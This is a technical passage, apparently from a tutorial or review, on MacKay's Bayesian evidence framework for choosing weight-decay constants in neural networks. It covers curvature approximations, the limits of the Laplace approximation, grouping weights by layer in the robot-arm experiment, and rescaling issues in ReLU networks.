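This looks inconsistent, because $\alpha$ describes a single prior over all weights. But if $\alpha$ is unknown, one has to average over it, and the average can come before or after the sum over peaks. Writing $Z_s(\alpha)$ for the contribution of peak $s$,

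$$\int P(\alpha)\sum_s Z_s(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_s\int P(\alpha)\,Z_s(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

On the right, each peak has its own integral, and most of that integral comes from the values of $\alpha$ that suit the peak. A solution with steep hidden units has large weights, so it needs a smaller $\alpha$ than a smoother solution of the same network.

Some of the peaks are copies of each other. Exchanging two hidden units, with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. A network with $h$ hidden units in one layer therefore has $2^h\,h!$ equivalent versions of each solution. The penalty is the same for all of them, so we correct for the copies by adding $\ln(2^h\,h!)$ to the log evidence. Bishop's toy network with four hidden units has 384 copies, which gives a correction of 5.95.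 A fifth unit would add another 2.3. The correction does not contain $\alpha$, so it matters only when comparing networks of different sizes. It also assumes that the copies do not overlap, which fails if two hidden units are nearly identical or if a hidden unit has weights close to zero.

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These units have no sign symmetry, but their weights can be rescaled continuously without changing the output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that this rescaling changes the computed evidence.

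Neither correction accounts for minima that training did not find. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the Laplace approximation as a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution", which also fits MacKay's version.

### Choosing a curvature matrix

Let $\mathbf g_n$ be the gradient of the network's output for example $n$ with respect to the weights. For squared error, the Hessian of $M$ is

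$$\mathbf A=\alpha\mathbf I+\beta\sum_n\mathbf g_n\mathbf g_n^{\mathsf T}+\beta\sum_n(y_n-t_n)\,\nabla\nabla y_n$$

Backpropagation can compute all of this exactly, in about $k^2$ operations per example. However, the last sum can have negative eigenvalues. Suppose one direction has a data curvature of $\lambda=-0.5$. With $\alpha=1$, it contributes $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)=-1$ to the effective number of parameters, although every contribution should lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.4$, the curvature of $M$ is also negative in that direction, so the quadratic approximation does not give a Gaussian that can be integrated.

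The Gauss–Newton approximation leaves out the last sum. If the network fits the data to within the noise, the errors $y_n-t_n$ are positive about as often as negative, and their contributions tend to cancel. The remaining term is a sum of outer products, so it never has a negative eigenvalue. It is also the exact Hessian of a different model, the network linearized around its trained weights. Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, used this to show that the approximation turns the network locally into a linear model, or equivalently a Gaussian process. The evidence computed with the approximation is therefore the evidence for this linear model.

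A full Gauss–Newton matrix has $k^2$ entries, and finding its determinant takes about $k^3$ operations. If there are fewer data points than weights, a matrix identity gives the same determinant from an $N\times N$ matrix. With the gradients stacked as the rows of $\mathbf J$,

$$\det(\alpha\mathbf I_k+\beta\mathbf J^{\mathsf T}\mathbf J)=\alpha^{k-N}\det(\alpha\mathbf I_N+\beta\mathbf J\mathbf J^{\mathsf T})$$

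(For a network with $C$ outputs, $NC$ replaces $N$.) Even so, the full matrix soon becomes too large to handle. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which an A100 graphics processor could handle the full matrix for at most 46,000 weights. For ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, the matrix would take up about two petabytes.

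Kronecker-factored curvature, or KFAC, avoids this problem by treating each layer separately. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ is the product $d_i a_j$, where $a_j$ is the value of the input and $d_i$ is the gradient backpropagated to the unit. Each entry of the layer's curvature is therefore an average of $d_i d_{i'}a_j a_{j'}$ over the data, which KFAC approximates by the average of $d_i d_{i'}$ times the average of $a_j a_{j'}$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights and a curvature block with $10^{12}$ entries, but KFAC stores only two matrices of a million entries each. If $q_i$ and $w_j$ are the eigenvalues of those two matrices, the eigenvalues of the whole block are $q_iw_j+\alpha$, so trying a new $\alpha$ takes little computation. The approximation ignores all correlations between layers and some of those within a layer.

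The cheapest choice is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight.

| Curvature | What it leaves out | Main cost | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | Nothing, but eigenvalues can be negative | $Nk^2+k^3$ | $k^2$ |
| Gauss–Newton | The network's own curvature | $Nk^2+k^3$, or $N^2k+N^3$ | $k^2$ or $N^2$ |
| Kronecker-factored | Also correlations between layers, and some within them | Eigenvalues of two small matrices per layer | Sum of squared layer widths |
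| Diagonal | All correlations between weights | About one pass through the data | $k$ |

The empirical Fisher is a variant that uses gradients of each example's log-likelihood instead of gradients of the output. In regression, this multiplies each outer product of output gradients by $\beta^2(y_n-t_n)^2$ instead of $\beta$. The two agree on average if the noise model is right, but an example that the network fits closely contributes almost nothing to the empirical Fisher.

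### Why α tolerates errors that ruin the evidence

The update for $\alpha$ depends on the trace of $\mathbf A^{-1}$, and the evidence depends on the determinant of $\mathbf A$. A direction with data curvature $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ to $\gamma$ and $-\tfrac12\ln(1+\lambda/\alpha)$ to the log evidence. As $\lambda$ increases, the contribution to $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the contribution to the log evidence keeps growing in magnitude.

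If an approximation overestimates $\lambda$ by a factor of two in 100 directions where the true value is $1000\alpha$, the effective number of parameters $\gamma$ rises from 99.90 to 99.95, so the update for $\alpha$ hardly changes. The log evidence, however, falls by 35, a factor of $10^{15}$ in the evidence. Errors in $\lambda$ have much effect on $\gamma$ only in directions where $\lambda$ is close to $\alpha$, and even there, doubling $\lambda$ from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$ raises a direction's contribution only from 0.5 to 0.67.

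This fits MacKay's experience in the energy competition, where the evidence was better at setting constants than at ranking networks. A recent comparison outside neural networks is consistent with this. In *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling*, Paulin, Jung and Benczúr (2026) estimated the gradient of the evidence by sampling from the posterior and compared this with the Laplace approximation on a controlled problem. The two methods led to similar hyperparameters. But when both predicted with the same hyperparameters, the average log-likelihood of the test data was 0.12 lower under the Gaussian approximation, or about 11 per cent less probability density per observation.

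The diagonal approximation can spoil the trace as well. Suppose that two hidden units have become nearly identical, so that the data determine the sum of their outgoing weights but not the difference. With $\alpha=1$ and a data curvature of 100 for each weight,

$$\mathbf A=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 201 and 1, so $\gamma$ is 0.995. Keeping only the diagonal makes both weights appear well determined and raises $\gamma$ to 1.98, which doubles the next value of $\alpha$. It also raises the determinant from 201 to 10,201, which lowers the evidence by a factor of seven. The diagonal approximation never underestimates the determinant, because for a matrix with positive eigenvalues the product of the diagonal entries is never smaller than the determinant. Strong correlations of this kind are common in networks, which is why MacKay called the diagonal approximation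 "no good".

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) tried it anyway in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* and found that it often worked, though the result depended on the type of network. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, choosing the constants with a diagonal empirical Fisher gave 80.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 80.5 per cent with KFAC. For a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the diagonal empirical Fisher gave 85.7 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent with KFAC. The objection still looks right for fully connected networks, the type MacKay worked with.

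For a fully connected network on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the log evidence per image was −0.158 with KFAC and −0.553 with the diagonal approximation, a total gap of about 24,000, though part of this comes from differences between the trained networks. Comparing evidence values from different curvature matrices is therefore meaningless, but rankings within one approximation can still be useful. Immer and colleagues trained around 40 networks of very different widths and depths on each of several image sets and ranked them by their diagonal evidence. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart, but 69 per cent on FashionMNIST. Some of the networks were tiny and plainly worse than others, which made them easier to rank.

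Many KFAC implementations add $\sqrt\alpha$ to the eigenvalues of each factor, a shortcut known as damping, which replaces $q_iw_j+\alpha$ with $(q_i+\sqrt\alpha)(w_j+\sqrt\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, $q_i=100$ and $w_j=0$, the correct value is 1, meaning that the data don't constrain this direction. The damped value is 101, so the direction appears well determined. In the tests of Immer and colleagues, damping reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 convolutional network from 80.5 to 76.4 per cent. The undamped form is preferable because it avoids this loss and takes no more computation.

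### How many data points per weight

MacKay observed that the Gaussian approximation to the posterior broke down when there were fewer than about three data points per weight. The posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, but with few data it stays wide in many directions, and the network is far from linear over such a wide range.

Modern networks are far from this limit. When Antorán and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the network had 460 weights for every image. The evidence can still be computed, because the Gauss–Newton matrix has at most $NC$ nonzero eigenvalues and all other directions contribute nothing to $\gamma$ or the Occam factor. The result is a sound evidence value for the linear model, but whether it is useful for the network has to be tested by experiment.

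The small regression problems that Immer and colleagues used are a good test because several of them fall below MacKay's limit. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units, so it had 401 weights for the yacht data (6 inputs) and 751 for the Boston housing data (13 inputs). The baselines used a single strength of weight decay, chosen by grid search on validation data. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better) for predictions from the trained weights alone.

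| Data set | Training points per weight | Tuned on validation data | Evidence, full Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.6 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| Yacht | 0.7 | 2.30 | 5.89 |
| Energy | 1.4 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| Concrete | 1.9 | 3.17 | 3.06 |
| Wine | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The evidence method clearly failed only on the yacht data, even though the Boston data had even fewer data points per weight. Oddly, the cruder KFAC matrix scored 1.48 on the yacht data, much better than the full Gauss–Newton matrix. Averaging the predictions over the posterior improved the full Gauss–Newton result to 3.51, still much worse than the 1.01 from a Laplace approximation tuned on validation data. A ratio below three data points per weight is therefore a warning that the evidence method may fail badly, but it may also work well, and one needs some held-out data to find out.

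### Classification

When the targets are classes, the network's outputs are probabilities, and the data term in $M$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to the correct classes. There is no noise variance to estimate, so $\beta$ disappears. The update for $\alpha$ stays the same. For two classes, with $p_n$ the predicted probability of one of them and $\mathbf g_n$ the gradient of the output before it is converted to a probability, the Gauss–Newton curvature becomes

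$$\mathbf A=\alpha\mathbf I+\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\mathbf g_n\mathbf g_n^{\mathsf T}$$

The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ is the variance of the predicted label. It is 0.25 when $p_n=0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p_n=0.99$, so examples with predictions near 0 or 1 add little curvature. If a network can separate all its training examples, larger weights push its predictions closer to 0 or 1 and the measured curvature shrinks. The likelihood then drops steeply towards weights that misclassify an example but barely changes towards larger weights, so the posterior is lopsided and a Gaussian approximates it poorly.

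Weight uncertainty also has a different effect on predictions. In regression with a linearised network, averaging over the posterior leaves the prediction where it was and only widens the error bar. In classification it changes the prediction itself. Let $a$ be the trained network's output before conversion to a probability, and $s^2=\mathbf g^{\mathsf T}\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf g$ its variance under the posterior. MacKay approximated the averaged probability by

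$$P\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),\qquad\sigma(a)=\frac1{1+e^{-a}}$$

With $a=4$, the trained weights alone give a probability of 0.98. If the posterior standard deviation $s$ of $a$ is also 4, averaging over the posterior gives 0.81. For an input far from the training data, $s$ is large and the probability moves towards one half, which is desirable.

Averaging over the posterior only helps if the posterior has about the right width. On a small set of handwritten digits, Immer and colleagues chose the constants with the full empirical Fisher and got 98.1 per cent accuracy from the trained weights alone. When they averaged over the corresponding posterior, accuracy fell to 86.9 per cent and the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.07 to 1.81. This is probably because the empirical Fisher replaces $p(1-p)$ by $(1-p)^2$ for an example whose correct class has probability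 $p$. At $p=0.99$ that makes the curvature about a hundred times too small, and the posterior far too wide. Averaging with the Gauss–Newton matrix did less harm but still worsened the log-likelihood on these digits. Averaging is correct in principle, but with an approximate posterior one should check it on held-out data before relying on it.

### When training stops before a minimum

The derivation of the evidence formula assumed that the slope of $M$ is zero at the trained weights. This can fail in practice, because people stop training early, use optimisers that keep jittering around a minimum, or start from published weights that someone else trained with a different penalty. In the one-weight example with an observation of 3, the evidence peaks at $\alpha=0.125$. If training always stops when the weight reaches 1, short of the minimum of $M$, the update $\alpha=\gamma/w^2$ uses too small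 a weight. It then settles where $\alpha=1/(1+\alpha)$, which gives $\alpha=0.62$, about five times too large.

If one keeps the slope in the calculation, the Gaussian integral gains an extra factor, which adds $\tfrac12\mathbf m^{\mathsf T}\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf m$ to the log evidence, where $\mathbf m$ is the gradient of $M$ at the current weights. Immer and colleagues tried this during training and got worse results. They think this is because the term effectively moves the weights by a full Newton step, a jump to where the minimum would be if $M$ were exactly quadratic, and such jumps usually diverge in a network.

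Antorán and colleagues found a better repair. Starting from the weights $\tilde{\mathbf w}$ at which training stopped, they replace the network by its linear approximation

$$h(\mathbf w,x)=y(x;\tilde{\mathbf w})+\mathbf g(x)^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf w-\tilde{\mathbf w})$$

For this model, minimising the penalised error is a convex problem with a single solution. They find that solution, use its weights instead of $\tilde{\mathbf w}$ in the penalty term of the evidence, update the constants, and repeat until the weights and constants settle. The curvature matrix stays fixed, so this takes much less computation than training the network again. In the one-weight example, the linear model is identical to the original model, and the procedure recovers $\alpha=0.125$.

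On a residual network with 46,000 weights, trained on MNIST with one constant, the repair reduced the test negative log-likelihood from 0.252 to 0.017. On ResNet-50 with KFAC, it fell from 0.570 to 0.190, or to 0.112 with a simplified form of the linear model. Training for longer did not remove the need for the repair, as the gap between the uncorrected and corrected predictions grew with more steps. One reason applies only to networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The size of the weights feeding such a layer does not affect the output, so shrinking them always lowers the penalty, and $M$ has no minimum.

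These figures are large, but they compare one evidence calculation with another, not with constants tuned on validation data. Because the network is never retrained, all the versions make the same central prediction and differ only in how uncertain it is. Choosing a constant this way can correct a network's overconfidence, but it cannot undo overfitting in the already trained weights.

### Updating the constants during training

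The new constants can limit overfitting only if training uses them. MacKay's loop trains to a minimum between updates, which takes too much computation for a large network. Immer and colleagues instead update the constants during a single training run. Every few passes through the data, they pause, compute the curvature at the current weights, and take several gradient steps on the evidence with the weights held fixed. In the image experiments, they did this every ten passes and took 100 steps each time. The curvature stays the same during those steps, so only the first one requires much computation. They ignored the slope of $M$, and the evidence estimate remained stable.

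With KFAC, this took about twice as long as one ordinary training run, so cross-validation could have tried only two settings in the same time. The largest residual networks had around 400 constants, far too many to set by grid search. The next table compares the KFAC version with its baselines.

| Data and network | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, evidence | Test log-likelihood, baseline | Test log-likelihood, evidence |
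|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% | 98.4% | −0.061 | −0.053 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.4% | 99.5% | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | −0.347 | −0.305 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | −0.258 | −0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | −0.680 | −0.644 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.7% | 86.1% | −1.060 | −0.595 |

The evidence method has the best result in every row, but the comparison is not equal. The method set separate constants for each layer, while the baselines used a prior precision chosen by cross-validation, except for the residual network, whose baseline used a published setting not cross-validated for this comparison. When Immer and colleagues also trained on altered copies of the images (data augmentation, a standard technique), the baseline residual network caught up in accuracy but still had worse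 log-likelihood and calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies. The improvement in the probabilities is therefore better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Later work extended the same calculation to choices other than weight decay. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) used it to learn which changes to an input, such as rotations, should leave the output unchanged. Mlodozeniec, Reisser and Louizos (2023) say in *Hyperparameter Optimization Through Neural Network Partitioning* that this work reported results only for networks up to ResNet-14 because the Hessian takes so much computation. Their own method, which needs no Hessian, splits the data into chunks and the weights into groups, trains each group on only some of the chunks, and scores the partial networks on chunks they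 were not trained on. It computes the gradient of that score with the weights held fixed, so it suits choices that directly affect the network's output. A weight-decay constant affects the output only through training, so its gradient would be zero.

The largest of these networks, ResNet-50, has about one sixtieth as many weights as the 1.4-billion-parameter language model that Kim and colleagues trained with heavier weight decay. More recent applications are mostly scientific. *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth $\tau$* (2025) applied both approaches, evidence updates during training and a Laplace approximation afterwards, to an image transformer that estimates the optical depth. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) is closer to MacKay's approach. It trains with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which already computes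 the Gauss–Newton matrix at each step, and uses the same kind of matrix in an outer loop to evaluate the penalty strengths.

Several packages automate most of these calculations. MATLAB's trainbr function combines Levenberg–Marquardt training with MacKay's updates and suits small regression networks. For PyTorch, laplace-torch provides full, Kronecker-factored and diagonal curvature, and a routine that updates the constants during training. *laplax* (2025) computes Laplace approximations and the log evidence in JAX. Its linearised form gives a valid covariance matrix at any weights, not only at a minimum, if the penalty is strictly convex, as weight decay is.

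### A procedure

For one weight-decay constant, the steps are as follows.

1. Rescale the inputs, and in regression the targets, to mean zero and variance one. Set $\alpha=1$ and, in regression, $\beta=1$. Start from small random weights.
2. Train on $M$ until the training error has levelled off. When training on batches of $m$ examples, multiply the batch's data term by $N/m$, or the penalty will be too strong. Put the penalty into the objective itself and switch off the optimiser's own weight decay.
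3. Compute the Gauss–Newton curvature of the data term. Use the full matrix if either $k$ or $NC$ is below a few tens of thousands, and KFAC without damping otherwise. Keep the diagonal for convolutional networks that are too large for KFAC.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_a$ and compute $\gamma=\sum_a\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\alpha)$. Replace $\alpha$ by $\gamma/2E_W$ and, in regression, $\beta$ by $(N-\gamma)/2E_D$, with both sums taken over the whole training set. For several outputs, replace $N$ by $NC$. If the constants oscillate, move only part of the way on a logarithmic scale.
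5. Train for a few more passes and return to step 3. Stop when $\ln\alpha$ changes by much less than $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ between updates, since the data cannot determine it more precisely than that.
6. Linearise the network at the final weights, solve the penalised linear problem, and compute $\alpha$ again from its solution. If the answer differs by more than a factor of two or three, the first value depended on where training stopped. Use the linear model's constants for the error bars, and check on held-out data whether the weight decay itself was reasonable.
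7. Repeat from several random starts, letting each solution keep its own constants. To compare networks by their evidence, use the same curvature matrix for all of them and add $\ln(2^h\,h!)$ for each layer of $h$ tanh units, or $\ln h!$ for ReLU units. If there are fewer than three data points per weight, rank them by validation error instead.
8. In regression, predict the network's output with variance $1/\beta+\mathbf g^{\mathsf T}\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf g$. In classification, compare the averaged probabilities with those of the trained weights on held-out data, and keep whichever has the better log-likelihood.

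## Deciding which weights share a constant

MacKay began the 1992 experiments with a single $\alpha$, which assumes that all weights have the same typical size. He dropped that assumption when the evidence and the test results disagreed.

### The robot-arm experiment

The task was to predict the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its two joints. The two segments of the arm have lengths 2.0 and 1.3, so

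$$y_1=2.0\cos x_1+1.3\cos(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=2.0\sin x_1+1.3\sin(x_1+x_2)$$

MacKay generated 200 input-output pairs and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates. The angles covered only part of their possible range. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* gives the limits as 0.453 to 1.932 on either side of zero for $x_1$, and 0.534 to 3.142 for $x_2$.

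The networks had one hidden layer of up to about 20 tanh units. A network with $h$ hidden units has $5h+2$ weights and biases, or 102 at $h=20$. The training set contained 400 target values. MacKay found about a hundred solutions by training from different random starts. He treated the noise level as known and used one $\alpha$ for all the weights in a network.

The evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units. *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* (Williams, 1994) reports that training error kept falling as MacKay added units, and that near 20 units it was almost as low as the best possible fit without weight decay. A single constant was therefore doing little to restrain the larger networks.

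The evidence was less successful at ranking individual solutions. Many solutions with low evidence did well on the test data. The possible explanations were noise in the test error, a bad approximation to the evidence, and a bad prior.

Test error is noisy. Even the exact robot-arm formula would have a total squared error of about 400 on 200 test pairs, in units of the noise variance, with a standard deviation of 28. Williams, who obtained the original training and test sets from MacKay, confirmed the noise by comparing the errors of 148 networks on the original test set and on a second one of the same size. This noise can change how solutions rank, but it doesn't explain why those with poor evidence do well so often.

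The Gaussian approximation was a less likely cause, because even the largest network had nearly four target values per weight, above MacKay's minimum of about three for the approximation. The remaining explanation was the prior.

### Why one constant for all layers is inconsistent

Suppose a network's inputs are lengths in metres. If we switch to centimetres, every input becomes 100 times larger, and we can keep the same function by dividing the weights from the inputs by 100 and leaving all other weights and biases unchanged. The table shows how such changes affect one hidden weight and one output weight.

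| Input unit | Hidden weight | Output weight | $E_W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |
| Metres | 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Centimetres | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

All three rows describe the same function, but the penalty on it differs by a factor of 16 million. In kilometres, a single $\alpha$ penalizes steep hidden units too heavily for the network to use them. In centimetres, it barely penalizes them, and a network uses steep units to fit noise. Raising $\alpha$ by a factor of 10,000 would restore the penalty on the hidden weight in centimetres, but it would also raise the penalty on the output weight by the same factor. With a separate constant for each layer, one can multiply only the hidden weights' constant by 10,000, which gives the network exactly the prior it had in metres.

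A change in the units of the targets works the same way at the other end of the network. It multiplies the output weights and output biases by a common factor and leaves the hidden layer alone. (The noise precision $\beta$ changes too.) Weights can therefore share a constant only if every change of units multiplies them all by the same factor. For MacKay's networks this gives three groups:

- the weights from inputs to hidden units, which change with the units of the inputs
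- the hidden biases, which change with neither
- the output weights and output biases, which change with the units of the targets.

Some networks also have direct connections from inputs to outputs. Those weights change with both sets of units, so they need a fourth group.

Rescaling the inputs and targets to unit variance removes the dependence on arbitrary units, but it does not justify a single weight decay constant, because the hidden and output weights may still need different typical sizes.

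### Three groups

With several groups, the penalty becomes $\sum_c\alpha_cE_c$, where $E_c$ is half the sum of squared weights in group $c$. In the log evidence, $\tfrac k2\ln\alpha$ becomes $\sum_c\tfrac{k_c}2\ln\alpha_c$, where $k_c$ is the number of weights in the group. Differentiating with respect to one constant gives the same kind of update as before:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{2E_c},\qquad\gamma_c=k_c-\alpha_c\,\mathrm{trace}_c(\mathbf A^{-1})$$

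Here $\mathrm{trace}_c$ is the sum of only the diagonal entries that belong to group $c$. The $\gamma_c$ sum to the total effective number of parameters. All the groups use the same Hessian, so two more constants require almost no extra computation.

When MacKay switched from a single decay rate to one for each of the three groups of weights, the evidence rose by a factor of up to about $10^{30}$ and correlated much better with test error. MacKay reported both correlations in the 1991 conference paper and called the new one "extremely good".

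A factor of $10^{30}$ sounds enormous, but in a network with 102 weights it amounts to a factor of about two per weight. Gains of this order arise whenever the layers differ moderately in scale. Take a network with 16 hidden units, and suppose that its 32 hidden weights have a typical size of 0.5 and its 34 output weights and biases a typical size of 3. A shared prior must have a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is too wide for the hidden weights and too narrow for the output weights. If the data determine all 66 precisely, giving each group its own constant raises the evidence by

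$$\exp\Big\{\tfrac12\big[66\ln 4.76-32\ln 0.25-34\ln 9\big]\Big\}\approx 10^{16}$$

where 4.76 is the average squared weight over both groups.

### Was the revision a fair test?

MacKay concluded that a disagreement between evidence and test error is a sign of a bad prior or a bad approximation. This is useful, but the reasoning can easily become circular. In the abstract of the 1992 paper, MacKay claims a good correlation "for learning models well matched to a problem". If a poor correlation is itself taken as proof that a model is badly matched, no result could count against that claim. MacKay also revised the prior after seeing the test results, which Wolpert objected to, so the improved correlation on the same test set is weak confirmation.

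Two other arguments for the three groups do not depend on the test set. The argument from units needs no data, and MacKay computed the rise in the evidence from the training data alone. Fitting two extra constants inflates the evidence a little. If a constant could lie anywhere over six orders of magnitude and the data determine it with a $\gamma_c$ of 10, its Occam factor is about 1/12. Two such constants therefore reduce the evidence by a factor of about 150, which is negligible beside the rise of $10^{30}$. Errors in the curvature are a more serious worry, but even if they favoured the three groups by 35 in the log evidence, a factor of about $10^{15}$ would remain.

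There is therefore a strong case for changing the prior, but much less support for the claim that the evidence predicts test error. In 1991 MacKay described the correlation as an empirical finding with no established theory behind it. Anyone who revises a prior in response to test results, as in this example, needs a fresh test set to measure the final network's performance.

Neal's experiments show that three constants chosen without validation data can prevent overfitting on this problem. Neal kept MacKay's groups, used 16 hidden units, treated the noise level as unknown, and sampled the weights together with a scale for each group. Neal then used the constants from these runs in ordinary training. Without weight decay, test error fell and then rose during training, so one would have had to stop at the right moment. The three constants removed the need to stop early.

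Averaging the outputs of the last 250 sampled networks gave a test error of 0.00559, slightly better than any of the conventional runs. The noise alone contributes about 0.0050 (two outputs, each with variance 0.0025), so little avoidable error was left. Each run took 500,000 passes through the training set, about four hours on Neal's computer. Neal did not test a single shared constant, so these results support using three groups but don't show how much the grouping contributed.

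### Biases and the shape of the prior

The three groups handle changes of scale but not of origin. Switching from Celsius to kelvin adds 273 to every input. To keep the same function, each hidden bias must change by 273 times its unit's input weight, and no choice of constants makes a Gaussian prior centred on zero consistent with both versions. Williams therefore leaves biases out of weight decay, which is equivalent to giving them a flat prior.

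A flat prior on the biases does no harm when one sets the constants for the remaining weights. But it prevents comparisons between networks of different sizes, because it is infinitely wide and so has no definite Occam factor, and larger networks have more biases. MacKay's separate group for the hidden biases allows these comparisons, provided one centres the inputs first.

Williams also questioned the Gaussian shape of the prior. The alternative is a Laplace prior (distinct from the Laplace approximation), which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of half the sum of their squares. A Gaussian prior pulls a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so hardly any weight ends at exactly zero. The Laplace prior's pull stays constant, so a weight goes to zero unless the training error is sensitive enough to it.

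Williams trained ten networks at each size from 5 to 20 hidden units on MacKay's data, using a single constant for all penalised weights. Training and test errors levelled off after about 13 units because training removed the surplus connections. A different prior shape therefore limited overfitting in the larger networks without grouping the weights. Williams did not compute the evidence for these networks, so we cannot rank this prior against MacKay's three groups, but the result makes it harder to attribute MacKay's problems in 1992 to the shared constant alone.

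The argument from units also applies to the Laplace prior, because absolute weights change with the units just as squared ones do. Williams's general method therefore gives each group of weights its own constant. In a second experiment, on one of the two coordinates, Williams used separate groups for input and output weights and began with 50 hidden units, so the network had 201 weights and biases for 200 target values. At noise levels above 0.05, no more than about 20 hidden units remained after pruning. To set the constants, Williams averaged over them before maximising, the approach MacKay rejected because it counts weights that the data do not determine. Removing each pruned weight from the count reduces that problem.

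### Rescaling inside a ReLU network

MacKay's argument concerns changes to the data, but ReLU networks have a further problem because their weights can change scale while the data and the function stay the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $s$ multiplies its output by $s$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ cancels this. Tanh units do not allow this rescaling, because doubling a tanh unit's input does not double its output.

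Pal and Rai work out the effect on $\alpha$ for the smallest possible network, $y=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, with $a$, $c$ and all the inputs positive. Let $q=a^2+c^2$ and $\kappa=\beta\sum_nx_n^2$, which measures how much information the data carry. The data determine only the product $ac$, so the Gauss–Newton matrix has one eigenvalue of $\kappa q$ and one of zero. This makes $\gamma=\kappa q/(\kappa q+\alpha)$, and since $2E_W=q$, MacKay's condition $\alpha=\gamma/2E_W$ becomes

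$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa q+\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha=\frac{-\kappa q+\sqrt{\kappa^2q^2+4\kappa}}{2}$$

With $\kappa=100$ and weights $(1,1)$, $q$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.50. With weights $(3,\tfrac13)$ the function is identical, but $q$ is 9.1, $\alpha$ is 0.11, and the evidence falls by a factor of 4.5. The predictions change much less, because the data determine them well. The variance of the output due to uncertainty in the weights differs by only 0.2 per cent between the two sets of weights. With weaker data, at $\kappa=1$, it differs by 19 per cent.

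Training to a true minimum of $M$ would remove the ambiguity. Among all pairs with $ac=1$, the penalty is lowest at $(1,1)$, so $(3,\tfrac13)$ is not a minimum. But reaching the minimum can take a very long time. In gradient descent with small steps, the gradient of the data term leaves the imbalance $a^2-c^2$ unchanged, and only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by about $1-2\eta\alpha$ per step. If the weight decay during training is weak, the final balance depends largely on the starting weights.

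Giving each layer its own constant does not solve this, because rescaling can differ from unit to unit, and these constants can compensate only if every unit in a layer has the same imbalance. Separate constants also introduce an ambiguity. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, multiplying one layer's constant by 4 and dividing the other's by 4 leaves the prior over functions unchanged, so the evidence can determine only the product of the two constants.

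### Balancing the units first

Pal and Rai's remedy is to convert every network to a standard version before computing the evidence. For each hidden unit, let $s_{\text{in}}$ be the length of its vector of incoming weights, including the bias, and $s_{\text{out}}$ the length of its vector of outgoing weights. They rescale the unit until

$$s_{\text{in}}^{\,1-\rho}=s_{\text{out}}^{\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. (They call it $\gamma$, which in the evidence framework already means the effective number of parameters.) At $\rho=0$ the incoming length is 1, at $\rho=1$ the outgoing length is 1, and at $\rho=0.5$ the two are equal. Rescaling one unit changes the lengths for its neighbours in adjacent layers, so the procedure sweeps through the network until the adjustments become negligible. It never took more than 200 sweeps, although a proof that it always converges exists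 only for $\rho=0.5$.

Converting the network first is equivalent to leaving the weights alone and giving each one a separate prior variance that grows and shrinks with the scale of its units. This still leaves only two numbers to choose, $\alpha$ and $\rho$. The choice of $\rho$ matters. If a unit's two weights multiply to 4, the standard version is $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ or $(4,1)$ for $\rho=0$, 0.5 or 1, and $q$ is 17, 8 or 17. The remedy thus makes the prior an explicit choice instead of letting it depend on the scales that training happened to produce. Pal and Rai choose $\rho$ by comparing the evidence over a grid of values.

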